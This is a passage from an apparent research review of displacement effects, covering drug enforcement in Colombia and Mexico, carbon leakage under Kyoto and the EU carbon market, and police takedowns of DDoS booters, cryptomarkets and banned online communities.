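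A diplomatic dispute led Colombia to promise Ecuador in 2006 that it would not spray coca within 10 kilometres of their border, which made a better comparison possible. *On the Effects of Enforcement on Illegal Markets* (Mejía, Restrepo and Rozo, 2017) compares coca on the two sides of the 10-kilometre line, where soil, climate and distance from the authorities should be much the same. It also compares changes in coca over time in similar places inside and outside the protected band. It estimates that spraying one more hectare reduces coca by 0.022 to 0.03 hectares, so the government would have to spray between 33 and 45 hectares to remove one.

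Farmers can keep growing coca in a sprayed field by washing the herbicide off the leaves, cutting the bushes back so that they regrow, or replanting. In those cases the spraying blocked little, so there was little to displace. The estimate therefore doesn't mean that 97% of the sprayed coca moved, and it doesn't show which of these responses was most common.

It also doesn't show whether the small amount of coca that spraying removed was replanted elsewhere. Replanting across the line would make spraying look more effective than it was. If farmers gave up 10 hectares on the sprayed side and planted 10 inside the protected band, total coca would be unchanged, but the gap between the two sides would change by 20 hectares, and the estimated effect of spraying would include all 20. The small estimate is strong evidence that spraying was a poor way to reduce coca, and Mejía and colleagues conclude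 that it was not cost-effective, but the estimate is compatible with a displacement share of zero or of 100%.

### Trafficking routes and violence in Mexico

Traffickers can usually change a route faster than a farmer can establish a new field. Dell (2015), in *Trafficking Networks and the Mexican Drug War*, studied what happened in Mexico when local governments turned against traffickers. The conservative PAN party led the national campaign against trafficking, so Dell compared towns where its mayoral candidate narrowly won with towns where the candidate narrowly lost. A few votes decide a close election, so the two groups of towns should be alike in most other ways.

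Drug-related violence rose substantially after the narrow PAN victories. Dell's evidence suggests that crackdowns weakened the traffickers who controlled a town and that rivals then fought to take it over.

Dell looked for effects elsewhere by modeling traffickers as taking the cheapest route through the road network to the United States. A PAN victory raises the cost of passing through a town, so the model predicts which other roads traffickers will use instead. Violence increased along the predicted detours. This is much better evidence of movement than a map of trafficking before and after a crackdown, because the model predicts where traffic should reappear and close elections determine when.

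Dell measured violence, which rose in the targeted towns as well as along the new routes, so a displacement share can't be calculated. As with violent crime on the patrolled corners in Camden, there was no reduction at the target for increases elsewhere to offset. The drug trade did move, and it brought some violence to the new routes.

Enforcement in one country can also increase violence in another without moving the trade. In *Scarcity without Leviathan*, Castillo, Mejía and Restrepo (2020) compared monthly cocaine seizures in Colombia with violence in Mexico. Seizures vary with the luck and skill of Colombian police and sailors, which have little to do with events in Mexican towns that month. When seizures made cocaine scarcer, violence in Mexico increased, especially in municipalities that were near the United States, had several cartels or strongly supported the PAN.

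Castillo and colleagues argue that scarcity raises prices, which gives armed groups more to fight over. They calculate that the decline in Colombian supply could account for 10% to 14% of the increase in Mexican violence between 2006 and 2009. Most of the increase therefore had other causes, and the crackdowns that Dell studied are an obvious candidate.

The annual figures fit the explanation less well than the monthly ones. Colombian supply fell from 522 to 200 tonnes over the period, according to the Cato Institute's *Scarcity without Leviathan*, a summary by the same researchers. The American street price of a pure gram rose from about 135 to 185 dollars. If Americans had bought 62% less cocaine at a price 37% higher, they would have spent about half as much as before, leaving traffickers less money to fight over. So either American buyers must have lost much less than 62% of their supply,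 perhaps because Peruvian cocaine or old stocks filled part of the gap, or the price in Mexico must have risen much more than the American price. These totals don't affect the monthly result, but they make it harder to say how much extra money the shortage brought in.

The same price rise is evidence against the strongest version of the balloon effect. If other suppliers had replaced all of Colombia's lost supply at the same cost, the price of cocaine should not have risen so much.

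### Problems with the metaphor

In *Popping the Balloon Effect* (2012), James Windle and Graham Farrell object that the balloon image is dismissive of drug enforcement because it assumes the hydraulic view of crime and a drug trade that nothing can damage. They distinguish ten types of displacement and argue that displacement is less extensive and less harmful than people often claim.

Later surveys support critics who dispute the balloon analogy's assumption that total cultivation stays constant. World coca area fell by almost half between 2000 and 2013 and then tripled, and world poppy area fell by 63% in three years. Some writers now describe an expanding balloon instead, but an analogy that allows the total to rise, fall or stay the same can't be used to predict how much enforcement achieves.

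Windle and Farrell instead propose a containment hypothesis, in which enforcement keeps the drug trade smaller than it would otherwise be, even if the trade keeps growing. If so, record coca harvests would not prove that enforcement has failed. Data from Bolivia slightly support this hypothesis. Eradication there fell by 77% in 2025, from 10,000 hectares to 2,273, and the coca area grew by 7%, or 2,400 hectares. However, that growth was less than a third of the drop in eradication, and one year in one country is weak evidence.

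Almost any harvest is compatible with containment, since nobody observes the larger harvest that enforcement supposedly prevented. The unsprayed band near Ecuador offers an approximate comparison. Coca there was only slightly more extensive than it would have been with spraying, so aerial spraying prevented very little cultivation, though containment may describe other kinds of enforcement.

In a chapter of LSE IDEAS's *Ending the Drug Wars* (2014), the economist Peter Reuter argued that the data on the balloon effect were too poor to show that enforcement had caused the movements attributed to it. According to InSight Crime, he argued that the drug trade had shifted only partly from Mexico to Central America, though many observers said Mexico's crackdown had pushed it there, and that criminal operations had moved more than drug routes. Mexico remained the main transit country for cocaine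 entering the United States, so the trade had expanded more than it had moved. In *Displacement effects of supply‐reduction policies in Latin America*, Garzon Vergara (2016) uses the term "cockroach effect" for the flight of criminal groups to new territory, to distinguish it from the movement of drug routes.

Reuter did accept one case, in which Dutch authorities seized more cocaine arriving through the Dutch Antilles and traffickers switched to a route through West Africa. He concluded that the effect was perhaps less universal than people claimed, but "real enough" that governments planning a crackdown should consider other countries (quoted in Watching America's *More Arguments Against a Futile War*, 2014). Dell's results, published a year later, largely resolve his objection about causation for routes inside Mexico, but not for crops. No study here isolates how much coca or poppy one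 country plants because another has stopped.

Windle and Farrell also think evaluators overlook diffusion of benefits. None of the three causal studies found any, though only Dell set out to trace effects on neighbouring places. The most favourable evidence comes from Malm and Tita's evaluation of "green teams", police squads in British Columbia, Canada, that dealt only with cannabis growing. It found fewer growing operations in the areas the teams covered and no significant displacement to surrounding areas. Indoor growers need a building and electricity rather than a remote valley, so the result may not apply to coca. The lack of displacement also doesn't show that the surrounding areas benefited.

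Their most unusual proposal is to use displacement as a policy tool, since moving takes traffickers time and a government may be able to push the trade somewhere it does less harm. The delay can last for years, and world poppy area was still far below its old level three years after the Taliban ban. Choosing a less harmful destination is harder. The traffickers Dell studied brought violence to the towns on their new routes, and poppy in Afghanistan has concentrated in the mountains of Badakhshan, where eradication in May and June 2026 set off protests in which several people died.

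## Carbon leakage: simulated forecasts and observed outcomes

Drug supply researchers had years of harvest and seizure records but rarely a good estimate of what would have happened without enforcement. Climate economists, by contrast, were simulating carbon leakage by the early 1990s, before the European Union opened its carbon market in 2005. There are still far more simulated leakage rates than observed ones.

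### How emissions rise abroad, and how they might fall

A company that pays for its carbon emissions may lose customers to untaxed foreign firms, as in the earlier cement example, and may also move its own production abroad. If it has kilns in several countries, it can shift production between them within months. Over the years, it may also build new kilns abroad as its old ones at home wear out. Economists call the quick shift operational leakage and the slow one investment leakage. Emissions can also rise abroad because fuel becomes cheaper there, as in the earlier oil example.

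As with malign displacement of crime, a partial shift in production can cancel the entire emissions cut. If foreign kilns emit twice as much per tonne of cement as domestic ones, leakage reaches 100% when half the lost domestic production moves abroad.

Emissions abroad can also fall. A firm that develops a cleaner process for its taxed plants may install it in its untaxed ones, and other governments may copy the policy. *Searching for carbon leaks in multinational companies* (Dechezleprêtre, Gennaioli and colleagues, 2021) models a company with plants inside and outside Europe. In this model, leaving new technology aside, emissions leak if the company can replace European production with foreign production more easily than its customers can do without the product. Otherwise, the carbon price raises the company's costs and prices everywhere, so it sells less worldwide and its foreign emissions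 fall too.

When the model includes new technology, the leakage rate doesn't necessarily rise steadily with the carbon price. At a low price, cleaner equipment isn't worth developing and a little production moves abroad. At a higher price, the company develops the equipment and uses it everywhere, so foreign emissions may fall. At a still higher price, so little production remains in Europe that the investment is no longer profitable, and leakage returns.

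### How a simulation produces a leakage rate

Most forecasts come from computable general equilibrium models, which represent the world economy as a set of linked markets. The modeller begins with a record of what each industry in each region produced, bought, sold and burned in one year, usually from the GTAP database. Equations then describe how firms and households respond to prices. The modeller takes some of the elasticities from other research and sets the remaining parameters so that the model reproduces the chosen year.

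Next, the modeller imposes a carbon cap on some regions, and a computer searches for prices at which supply equals demand in every market. The modeller then calculates the leakage rate by comparing emissions at those prices with emissions in the counterfactual, which is the same model without the cap. The accuracy of this rate is limited by the accuracy of the model's equations.

Böhringer, Balistreri and Rutherford (2012), in *The Role of Border Carbon Adjustment in Unilateral Climate Policy*, compared forecasts of the same policy from different models (12, according to the Kiel Institute). In each model, a group of developed countries cut its emissions by enough to reduce the world total by 10% after leakage. Leakage ranged from 5% to 19%, with a mean of 12%. At the mean rate, the group would have to cut its emissions by 11.4% of the world total. The models shared the same base data, so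 the nearly fourfold spread must come from differences in their equations and elasticities.

In *Would Border Carbon Adjustments prevent carbon leakage and heavy industry competitiveness losses?*, Branger and Quirion (2013) collected 310 leakage estimates from 25 studies. The estimates typically ranged from 5% to 25%, with a mean of 14%. They used a regression to find which assumptions affected the estimates. One was the Armington elasticity, which measures how readily buyers replace a domestic product with the same kind of product from abroad. Studies that tested high values got leakage rates about 3.4 percentage points above those with low values. Models of the whole economy gave rates about 6 points higher than models of single industries, most of which leave out the effect of cheaper fuel. Letting the capped countries pay for reductions elsewhere lowered the rate by about 8 points, as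 did covering all greenhouse gases instead of carbon dioxide alone.

The effect of deeper cuts on leakage is less clear. In one simulation for Europe, leakage fell from 32% to 27% as the emissions cut increased from 10% to 30%, but in another it rose from 15% to 21%.

The regression left about half the variation unexplained. Branger and Quirion also had to omit how strongly fuel producers respond to a lower price, because most of the studies didn't report it. That response largely determines leakage through cheaper fuel, which they describe as the larger channel in these models.

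The two reviews agree fairly well, but they overlap. Of the 25 studies, 14 came from the same journal issue as the model comparison, and nearly all the whole-economy models used GTAP data. Branger and Quirion also point out that modellers compare their results with earlier ones and can adjust their settings, which makes the estimates more similar.

Their sample also leaves out some extreme results because they accepted only studies that had simulated a border charge. They describe leakage above 100% as far outside the range in the literature, but *Kyoto and Carbon Leakage* (Aichele and Felbermayr, 2011) cites a model by Mustafa Babiker in which it reached 130%. Leakage can also be much higher for a small country than for a large group of countries. *Carbon leakage in a small open economy* (Beck, Kruse-Andersen and Stewart, 2020) simulated an economy-wide carbon tax in Denmark and found leakage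 of around 70%.

### Trade after the Kyoto Protocol

Under the Kyoto Protocol of 1997, 37 industrialised countries accepted limits on their emissions. China and India had no limits, and the United States never ratified the treaty. Most of the countries with limits ratified it between 2001 and 2003, so Aichele and Felbermayr could look for leakage by comparing trade before and after ratification.

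They calculated the carbon content of trade among 40 countries in 12 industries from 1995 to 2007. The carbon content of a car, for example, includes the emissions from making its steel and from generating the electricity for the steelworks. They compared pairs of countries in which only one had a Kyoto limit with pairs in which both or neither did. They controlled for anything that changed a country's trade with all its partners in a given year, such as a recession. This also accounts for most of the reasons a country might have ratified.

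They estimate that a country with a limit imported about 8% more carbon from a country without one than it would have otherwise, and that each dollar of those imports contained about 3% more carbon. They conclude that Kyoto caused leakage.

The 8% is less direct evidence of leakage than it sounds. It comes from a single coefficient on the difference between two countries' commitments, and that coefficient combines the effects on committed countries' imports and exports. When Aichele and Felbermayr estimated the two effects separately, a limit on the importer raised its carbon imports by only 2%, which was not statistically significant. A limit on the exporter reduced its export sales by about 10% and the carbon in each dollar of exports by about 8%. The lost sales may be leakage if the customers turned to countries without limits, but the cleaner exports are not. The separate estimates are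 more open to bias, however, because they lack the yearly controls for each country.

The estimated effect also depends on the method. Using year-to-year changes gave 2%, while comparing averages for 1997–2000 and 2004–2007 gave 10%. Leaving out China and the former communist countries reduced the estimate from 8% to 3%. China joined the World Trade Organization in 2001, just as countries began to ratify Kyoto, and its exports grew greatly.

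The results by industry are stronger evidence of leakage than the average is. Carbon imports rose by 8% to 24% in 8 of the 12 industries, with the largest increases in carbon-intensive ones such as metals and paper. A later study, *The effects of the Kyoto Protocol on the carbon trade balance*, attributes three quarters of the observed leakage to metals, machinery and transport equipment.

Aichele and Felbermayr acknowledge that these results do not give a leakage rate, because they did not estimate how much the treaty reduced emissions at home. Suppose a country would have imported 50 million tonnes of carbon from countries without limits, and the treaty raised this to 54 million. The leakage rate would be 10% if the treaty also cut 40 million tonnes at home, but 50% if it cut only 8 million.

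In a 2018 slide presentation, Felbermayr also compares domestic emissions with carbon footprints, which count the emissions from everything a country consumes, wherever it was made. Because countries chose whether to ratify Kyoto, he and Aichele used their ratification of the International Criminal Court to predict their Kyoto commitments. Felbermayr (2018) reports that Kyoto reduced domestic emissions but did not affect footprints. Taken literally, this means that additional net imports replaced the entire domestic cut, so leakage was close to 100%. But failing to detect a change in footprints is much weaker evidence than showing that there was none, and the method assumes that joining the court is linked to emissions only through Kyoto.

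### Companies under the European carbon market

The EU Emissions Trading System covers about 14,000 power stations and industrial plants. It requires their owners to hold a permit for each tonne emitted and caps the total number of permits. In *Does the EU ETS Cause Carbon Leakage in European Manufacturing?*, Naegele and Zaklan (2019) tested whether industries with higher permit costs began to import more, measured in both money and carbon. They found no evidence of leakage. In a preliminary version, *Has the European Emissions Trading System Induced Carbon Leakage in European Manufacturing?*, they estimated that carbon costs ranged from 0.1% to 50% of a product's price, so some industries were much more at risk of losing business than others.

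Dechezleprêtre and colleagues followed 1,122 multinational companies from 2007 to 2014, using the emissions they reported by region to the non-profit Carbon Disclosure Project. Of these, 261 owned plants covered by the EU system. If the system had pushed their emissions abroad, Europe's share of each company's total should have fallen faster than it did in companies outside the system. The difference between the two groups was close to zero, including in industries that the European Commission considers at risk of leakage.

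They conclude that the data rule out a leakage rate above about 14%. Their estimates in tonnes are less conclusive. For the average regulated company, the system reduced yearly emissions in Europe by 0.52 million tonnes, or 8.7%, while emissions elsewhere rose by 0.11 million. Dividing the increase by the reduction gives a leakage rate of 21%, and their narrower samples give between 6% and 20%. The foreign increases are all statistically insignificant, so they don't show that leakage occurred, but they are about the size that the simulations predict.

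The 14% limit also depends on an unusual denominator. Dechezleprêtre and colleagues divided the largest shift abroad that the data allow by the whole fall in these companies' European emissions between 2008 and 2014, whatever caused it. A leakage rate should count only the fall that the policy caused. A rough calculation using their own estimates of that fall and the average emissions of a regulated company raises the limit to about 21% to 37%. However, their method tends to overstate leakage, because it treats any fall in Europe's share as a move abroad.

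Their study covers only movement within companies. They argue that multinationals should leak the most because these companies already have plants abroad. But leakage also occurs when a European steelmaker loses customers to an unrelated foreign firm, which would not raise the steelmaker's own foreign emissions.

Other studies they cite cover part of this gap. In an early draft, Colmer and colleagues (2020) found that French manufacturers in the system cut emissions by 8% to 12% compared with unregulated ones, with no loss of jobs or value added. If many customers had switched to foreign suppliers, output and jobs should have fallen. A study of companies in four countries found a 10% cut in emissions and no increase in imported components.

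Studies of investment are less reassuring. Italian companies in the system opened slightly more foreign subsidiaries and made a larger increase in production at existing ones, especially in industries that trade a lot. German companies also invested more abroad, but most of the increase came from a few companies that had little heavy equipment to leave behind. Neither study measured emissions, so it is unclear whether the foreign plants replaced European ones.

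### Low prices and free permits

The forecasts and the European results conflict less than they appear to. The mean simulated rates of 12% and 14% fall within the range that Dechezleprêtre and colleagues could not rule out. The simulations also include the effect of cheaper fuel, which a comparison between companies can't detect because companies outside the European system can buy the cheaper fuel too. If cheaper fuel accounts for more than half of a 14% rate, lost customers and relocated plants account for less than 7%. None of the European studies described here could reliably distinguish such a low rate from zero.

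A common objection is that little leakage appeared because carbon was cheap. The permit price fell from 24 euros a tonne in 2008 to 4 in 2013. But a low price doesn't necessarily mean a low leakage rate, since it reduces the cut at home as well as the increase abroad. The objection depends on a threshold, such as a fixed cost of moving that companies will pay only when carbon is expensive enough, which is plausible for a steelworks. In a survey of about 800 manufacturers, regulated firms were more likely than others to say they would consider reducing their European operations in response to future carbon prices.

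Dechezleprêtre and colleagues looked for such a threshold in the price changes during their study. Their estimates were consistent with leakage only at higher prices, but were not statistically significant. A higher price reduced Europe's share of a company's emissions if its foreign plants faced strict climate policies, but not if they faced lax ones, which is the opposite of the pattern expected from leakage.

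Leakage can occur at low carbon prices when production is easy to move, as it was for electricity in the north-eastern United States. From 2009, a group of states capped emissions from their power plants, and permits cost only a few dollars in the early years. Power companies could buy electricity over existing lines from states outside the group. Nobody had to build or close anything, so most of the switching costs that discourage a steelworks from relocating were absent. Harrison Fell and Peter Maniloff (2018) found that coal plants inside the group generated less and gas plants in neighbouring states generated more.

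This was benign displacement, because gas emits less than coal. If a gas plant emitting 0.4 tonnes of carbon dioxide per megawatt-hour replaces all the output cut by a coal plant emitting 1 tonne, the displacement share is 100% measured by electricity but 40% measured by emissions.

Free permits are a second reason to doubt the European results. Governments gave them to industries at risk of leakage, and a company could expect to lose them if it shut its plant, which gave it a reason to stay. It still had a reason to cut emissions because it could sell the permits it didn't use. The lack of leakage in those industries could mean that the risk was small or that the free permits prevented it, and the studies can't distinguish between these explanations.

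The price of European permits has risen steeply since 2018, passing 80 euros by 2022, and free permits have become scarcer. Evidence from before 2015 shows that a modest carbon price can reduce emissions without moving most of them abroad, but it is a poor guide to what companies will do with higher prices and fewer free permits.

### Border charges and wider coalitions

Free permits keep production at home partly by protecting it from the cost of carbon, which also gives customers less reason to cut their use of steel or cement. A border charge instead makes importers pay for the carbon in foreign goods and, in its fullest form, also refunds the carbon cost on exports.

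In the comparison by Böhringer and colleagues, border charges reduced mean leakage from 12% to 8%. Branger and Quirion found mean leakage of 14% without charges and 6% with them, but the difference was 6 points after they adjusted for other features of the studies. The next table gives their predictions for a 20% cut in emissions, with 95% confidence intervals. The charge in the last column applies to all goods, is based on foreign producers' actual emissions and includes export refunds.

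| Who cuts emissions | Leakage without a border charge | Leakage with a broad border charge |
|---|---|---|
| Europe | 17% (7% to 27%) | 0% (−21% to 21%) |
| Industrialised countries except Russia | 12% (1% to 24%) | −4% (−27% to 19%) |
| The same countries and China | 10% (−3% to 22%) | −7% (−31% to 17%) |

A wider coalition lowers leakage because it leaves fewer places for production to move to and fewer buyers for the cheaper fuel. Adding China lowers leakage surprisingly little in these predictions, and the intervals are too wide to show how much a particular coalition or charge would lower it. Charging all goods instead of only energy-intensive ones lowered leakage the most, by about 11 points. Export refunds lowered it by 4 points, and basing the charge on foreign producers' actual emissions lowered it by about 3.

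Border charges cannot stop leakage through cheaper fuel, because a foreign power station that burns the oil or gas may export nothing. They also move much of the cost of climate policy to other countries. In simulations by Böhringer and colleagues, economic losses in the countries that cut emissions were three times those elsewhere without a border charge, and equal to them with one. Poorer countries might join the countries cutting emissions to avoid the charge, or retaliate with their own tariffs.

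The EU's border charge took effect in January 2026 and covers a short list of goods, including cement, steel, aluminium and fertiliser. The rate is tied to the price of European permits, and importers begin paying in 2027 for their 2026 purchases. Under the rules adopted in 2023, free permits for the same industries shrink each year and end in 2034. Those rules include no export refund, but 87% of the border-charge estimates that Branger and Quirion collected assumed one. The simulations therefore probably overstate how much the European charge will reduce leakage, particularly in industries that export much of their output.

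### The waterbed effect

Emissions can also move between places covered by the same cap. Suppose a carbon market issues 1,000 permits and one member country closes a coal plant that used 50 of them. The owner no longer needs those permits, the permit price falls, and other companies buy and use them, now or in a later year. Total emissions stay at 1,000, so the displacement share is 100%. Economists call this the waterbed effect, because pressing down on one part of a waterbed raises another. The market's rules keep total emissions constant, whereas the balloon analogy only assumes a constant total for drugs.

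The effect makes it hard for one country to achieve much by adding its own policy to a shared cap. It may help explain the high leakage rate in the Danish simulation, which includes EU climate policies. But the cap also keeps total emissions from rising when production moves within the market. A factory that relocates from France to Poland still needs permits, and each tonne it emits leaves one tonne less for other emitters.

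The European cap is no longer completely fixed. Since 2019 a reserve has withdrawn permits from the market when companies hold a large surplus, and since 2023 the EU has cancelled many of the permits in it. Grégoire Perino pointed out in 2018 that these rules would temporarily weaken the waterbed effect. If a country closes a coal plant while the surplus is large, some of the unused permits go into the reserve and are never used, so total emissions fall. Once the surplus shrinks enough for withdrawals to stop, closing a plant again frees permits for others to use.

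## Online takedowns and bans: evidence from digital traces

Researchers can sometimes see an account leave one site and appear on another, whereas they cannot follow a tonne of carbon from a closed kiln to a new one. Evidence on online takedowns also comes closest to hosted AI services, which people use over the internet. Familiarity decay should matter less online, where distance is no obstacle and substitutes are easy to find. Someone whose usual site closes needs only a new account and a way to pay, much like a user banned by an AI company.

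The comparison with AI is limited because most of the sites below are illegal, so their users already have reasons to hide. Police also tend to close a whole service, whereas an AI company bans individual accounts and stays open.

### Attacks for hire

A denial-of-service attack floods a website or home connection with so much traffic that it stops working. Websites called booters sell these attacks by subscription, typically for 10 to 20 dollars a month, to people with little technical skill. Some customers use them to disconnect opponents from online games, and some teenagers have used them to disrupt school exams.

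Collier, Thomas and colleagues (2019), in *Booting the Booters*, measured attacks using five years of data from decoy servers that attackers tried to use to amplify their traffic, and the running attack totals that booters publish to impress customers. They modelled the weekly number of attacks from 2016 to 2019, allowing for growth and seasonal variation, and looked for periods when attacks fell well below the expected level.

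In December 2018 the FBI arrested three booter operators and seized 15 web domains, which took seven booters offline. Attacks stayed about 32% below the expected level for ten weeks. Two of the three major booters closed, and as the market recovered, the third took about 60% of it. Displaced customers overwhelmed some smaller booters, which then stopped working properly, so a lack of spare capacity probably slowed the displacement. The attack totals reported by the booters themselves began to grow again in March, when one of the closed booters returned under a similar name.

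Closing a single booter achieved less. When police took down Webstresser, the biggest booter at the time, attacks fell by 21% for three weeks. Several smaller booters disappeared too, probably because they had been reselling Webstresser's attacks rather than because their operators were frightened. But attacks on Dutch addresses more than doubled for four weeks, presumably in revenge against the Dutch police, who had led the operation.

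Collier and colleagues found the drops first and then matched them to events in the news, so some matches could be coincidences. The December 2018 result is the best supported because *DDoS Hide & Seek* (Kopp, Santanna and colleagues, 2019) also found a temporary reduction, using traffic records from an internet exchange and two internet providers.

A larger operation began in December 2022, when the FBI seized the domains of 48 booters, about half of those then working. Vu, Kristoff and colleagues (2025) report in *Assessing the Aftermath* that 25 came back, half of those within 19 hours. In May 2023 police seized 11 booters, nine of them for the second time, and all 11 came back. The first wave may have driven out the less committed operators. The remaining operators also seem to have become more careful, since 88% of the domains seized in the first wave were registered in the United States,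 compared with 69% of those seized in the second.

Most customers did not follow the booters to their new addresses. The sites seized in the first wave had received 20,000 to 25,000 visits a day, but their replacements settled at about 5,000. Attacks worldwide still recovered within about six weeks, after falling by 20% to 40%. Part of the fall may have been the usual Christmas lull. The second wave had no clear effect.

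The two largest booters escaped both waves of takedowns but grew no faster than before, and much of the recovery came from small new booters. Counting only visits to the reopened sites would therefore put displacement at roughly a fifth to a quarter, even though attacks had returned to their old level. When a harmful service is shut down, counting its successor's customers is a poor way to measure how much harm has moved.

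Small obstacles can still stop many customers. After PayPal began closing booters' accounts, only 11% of the customers who had used PayPal to pay a booter called vDOS switched to Bitcoin (Brunt, Pandey and McCoy, 2017, cited in Collier and colleagues). Most of the others evidently found switching difficult enough that they left vDOS, though some may have found a booter that still took PayPal.

### Time to recovery

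Most of these effects faded, so their duration matters as much as their size. Time to recovery is how long harm takes to return to the level expected without the intervention. Multiplying the average fall in harm by this time gives a rough total of the harm prevented. For example, a 32% fall that lasts ten weeks prevents about as many attacks as a complete stop that lasts 3.2 weeks.

| Intervention | Fall in attacks | Duration | Weeks' worth of attacks prevented |
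|---|---|---|---|
| HackForums closes its booter section, October 2016 | 30% | 13 weeks | 3.9 |
| Police close Webstresser, April 2018 | 21% | 3 weeks | 0.6 |
| FBI seizes 15 domains, December 2018 | 32% | 10 weeks | 3.2 |
| First wave of seizures, December 2022 | 20% to 40% | At most about 6 weeks | 1.2 to 2.4 |
| Second wave, May 2023 | No clear fall | None | None measurable |

HackForums is a large hacking forum where booters advertised and customers compared them. The forum closed the place where people found booters, without closing any booters themselves, and by this measure it prevented the most attacks. The difficulty of finding a supplier may therefore matter even when substitutes are plentiful. However, the forum acted just after police had arrested the operators of vDOS, so its action may not explain the whole effect.

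The displacement share depends heavily on the time window. Suppose police close booters that sell 40 of every 100 attacks, and the weekly total falls from 100 to 70 for six weeks before returning to 100. During those six weeks the displacement share is 25%, because 10 of the 40 blocked attacks reappear each week. Over a full year, the closures block 2,080 attacks but reduce the total by only 180, so the share is 91%. This assumes the closed booters would otherwise have operated all year. If they would have failed after 12 weeks anyway, the share is about 63%.

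### Drug markets after Operation Onymous

Cryptomarkets are websites where dealers sell drugs for bitcoin. Buyers and dealers reach them through Tor, a network that hides their internet addresses. In November 2014 an international police operation called Onymous closed several, including Silk Road 2, Cloud Nine and Hydra, but left two large ones, Agora and Evolution, running.

Décary-Hétu and Giommoni (2017), in *Do Police Crackdowns Disrupt Drug Cryptomarkets?*, used copies of all five sites, which an independent researcher had been saving since January 2014. They matched dealers across markets by username, checked near-matches by hand, and used the number of customer reviews as a proxy for sales.

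| Where dealers sold before the operation | Still selling on Agora or Evolution after 4 weeks | After 12 weeks |
|---|---|---|
| Only on markets that police closed | 6% | 8% |
| Only on Agora or Evolution | 75% | 81% |
| On both kinds of market | 86% | 89% |

After the closure, most dealers who already had an account on a surviving market carried on, while few of the others reappeared there. They may have continued because they had a substitute ready, but dealers who used several markets were probably also the most committed.

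Décary-Hétu and Giommoni interpreted the operation's early effects as diffusion of benefits. Sales also fell on the untouched markets, fewer new dealers joined, and a quarter of existing dealers had disappeared after four weeks. The disappearances are weak evidence, because most dealer accounts are short-lived and the study doesn't show how many would have disappeared in an ordinary month.

In a simple market model, removing sellers either raises prices or leads rivals to replace the lost sales. Here sales fell and prices did not rise, so demand had probably fallen too. The study cannot rule out a hidden price rise, such as dealers sending weaker drugs at the same price. Buyers also seem to have become more careful, concentrating their purchases on fewer dealers.

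The benefit lasted one to two months, and sales then soon rose to about twice their old level. Décary-Hétu and Giommoni can't say how much of the increase was displacement, because the markets had been growing quickly before the operation. Nearly all the dealer names on a market could disappear without customers losing their supply for long. Other dealers may have taken over the sales, or the same ones may have returned under new names.

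*The recovery of online drug markets following law enforcement and other disruptions* reports that the number of vendor names across 39 cryptomarkets fell by 627 after Operation Onymous and by 910 after Evolution closed in 2015.

### Closing a site and undermining trust

After an ordinary closure, a dealer can take his reputation to another market by keeping his username and his encryption key, which works as a signature. Police can make this harder by giving dealers a reason to abandon their old identities.

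In July 2017, as part of Operation Bayonet, the FBI took down AlphaBay, the largest cryptomarket, without announcing it. Many of AlphaBay's users fled to a rival, Hansa, which the Dutch police had secretly taken over. The police ran Hansa for 27 days and read messages that users thought were encrypted, then closed the site and announced the operation.

van Wegberg and Verburgh (2018), in *Lost in the Dream?*, examined the 220 vendors who joined another cryptomarket, Dream Market, in July and August 2017. They looked up each vendor's username and key on other markets, using a search engine that let buyers check a vendor's past sales and reviews. They traced 131 of the 220. About half of the 220 had come from AlphaBay alone, 8% had been on both closed markets, and only 2% had come from Hansa alone. The other 40% had no known past.

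Infiltrating Hansa appears to have disrupted vendors more than simply taking down AlphaBay did. This is plausible because Hansa vendors had good reason to think police knew their usernames. But Hansa was much smaller than AlphaBay, so fewer of its vendors would have turned up elsewhere in any case. Vendors who quit also look the same in these data as those who started again under new identities. Even if most started again, they lost the reputations that had brought them customers, so the infiltration made moving harder. But to achieve this, police had to keep a drug market open for almost a month.

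Of the traceable vendors, 34% had changed their username, their key or both. The true share who took precautions could be higher, because a vendor who changed both without making a mistake would appear to be new. If every apparently new vendor was actually an old one, about 61% of the 220 vendors had taken precautions.

Britain's National Crime Agency (NCA) tried a cheaper way to undermine trust. It set up fake booters that collected registrations and then warned the people who signed up. Light Blue Touchpaper's *Taking Down Booters* points out that the worry that the next booter may belong to the police can deter customers from using even sites that the police have never touched. This is the deterrence mechanism that Clarke and Weisburd proposed for diffusion of benefits. But the NCA's sites drew only about 7,000 visits in two months, and Vu and colleagues could not separate the fake sites'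 effect from that of the seizures.

The NCA's advertising campaign gives better evidence. From December 2017 to June 2018, it paid for Google adverts telling British users who searched for booters that denial-of-service attacks were illegal. Attacks on British targets stopped growing, while attacks on American targets grew faster than before. Growth in Britain resumed a few months after the adverts ended. A customer who decides not to attack anyone doesn't need another booter, so this approach should cause less displacement than closing a site. However, similar adverts in other European countries had mixed results.

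### Banned communities

When a site bans a community, its members lose a meeting place and an audience. In *You Can't Stay Here* (2017), Chandrasekharan and colleagues studied Reddit's 2015 ban of two hate forums, r/fatpeoplehate and r/CoonTown. More members than expected stopped using Reddit. Those who stayed cut their use of hate speech by at least 80%, and the forums they moved to did not become noticeably more hateful.

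This is strong evidence against displacement within Reddit, but the study did not follow people who left the site. It also identified hate speech from a list of words typical of the banned forums, so members who switched to new slurs would appear to be using less hate speech.

In *Do Platform Migrations Compromise Content Moderation?* (2021), Horta Ribeiro and colleagues followed two communities, r/The_Donald and r/Incels, that set up their own websites after Reddit acted against them. Both had fewer posts, active users and newcomers after the move. But posts by former members of r/The_Donald showed more signs of hostility and radicalisation than before.

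A smaller but more extreme community is a form of malign displacement. Suppose a forum has 1,000 posts a day, of which 100 are abusive, and after a ban its new site has 400 posts a day. If a fifth of those are abusive, 80 abusive posts remain, so the displacement share is 40% for all posts but 80% for abusive ones. The ban would increase total abuse only if the proportion of abusive posts on the new site were more than two and a half times that on the old one.

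Even that total omits two opposing effects. Abuse on an isolated site reaches fewer outsiders and attracts fewer recruits. But if a ban leaves a few members more willing to commit violence, the harm could outweigh the benefit of a large fall in posts. Counts of hostile words are a poor guide to that risk.

The smaller site may also recover. Vu and colleagues cite a case from late 2022 in which several technology companies acted quickly to shut down a forum devoted to hate and harassment, but the forum had recovered after a few months.

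### People who leave no trace

In all these studies, people who carry on under the same name are easier to follow than people who quit. The 8% of dealers who moved after Onymous is therefore a minimum, since some of the others may have changed their names, joined a smaller cryptomarket or gone back to selling in person rather than stopped selling. The Dream Market study began with vendors who had already arrived at a market, so it can show how they behaved but not what share of AlphaBay's vendors moved.

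Changes of method can also hide displacement. After the December 2018 takedown, Collier and colleagues saw attacks level off on their decoy servers while the booters' own attack totals started growing again. They believe that booters had switched to networks of hijacked computers, which send traffic straight to the victim, bypassing the decoys. A study using only the decoy data would have overestimated how long the takedown's effect lasted.

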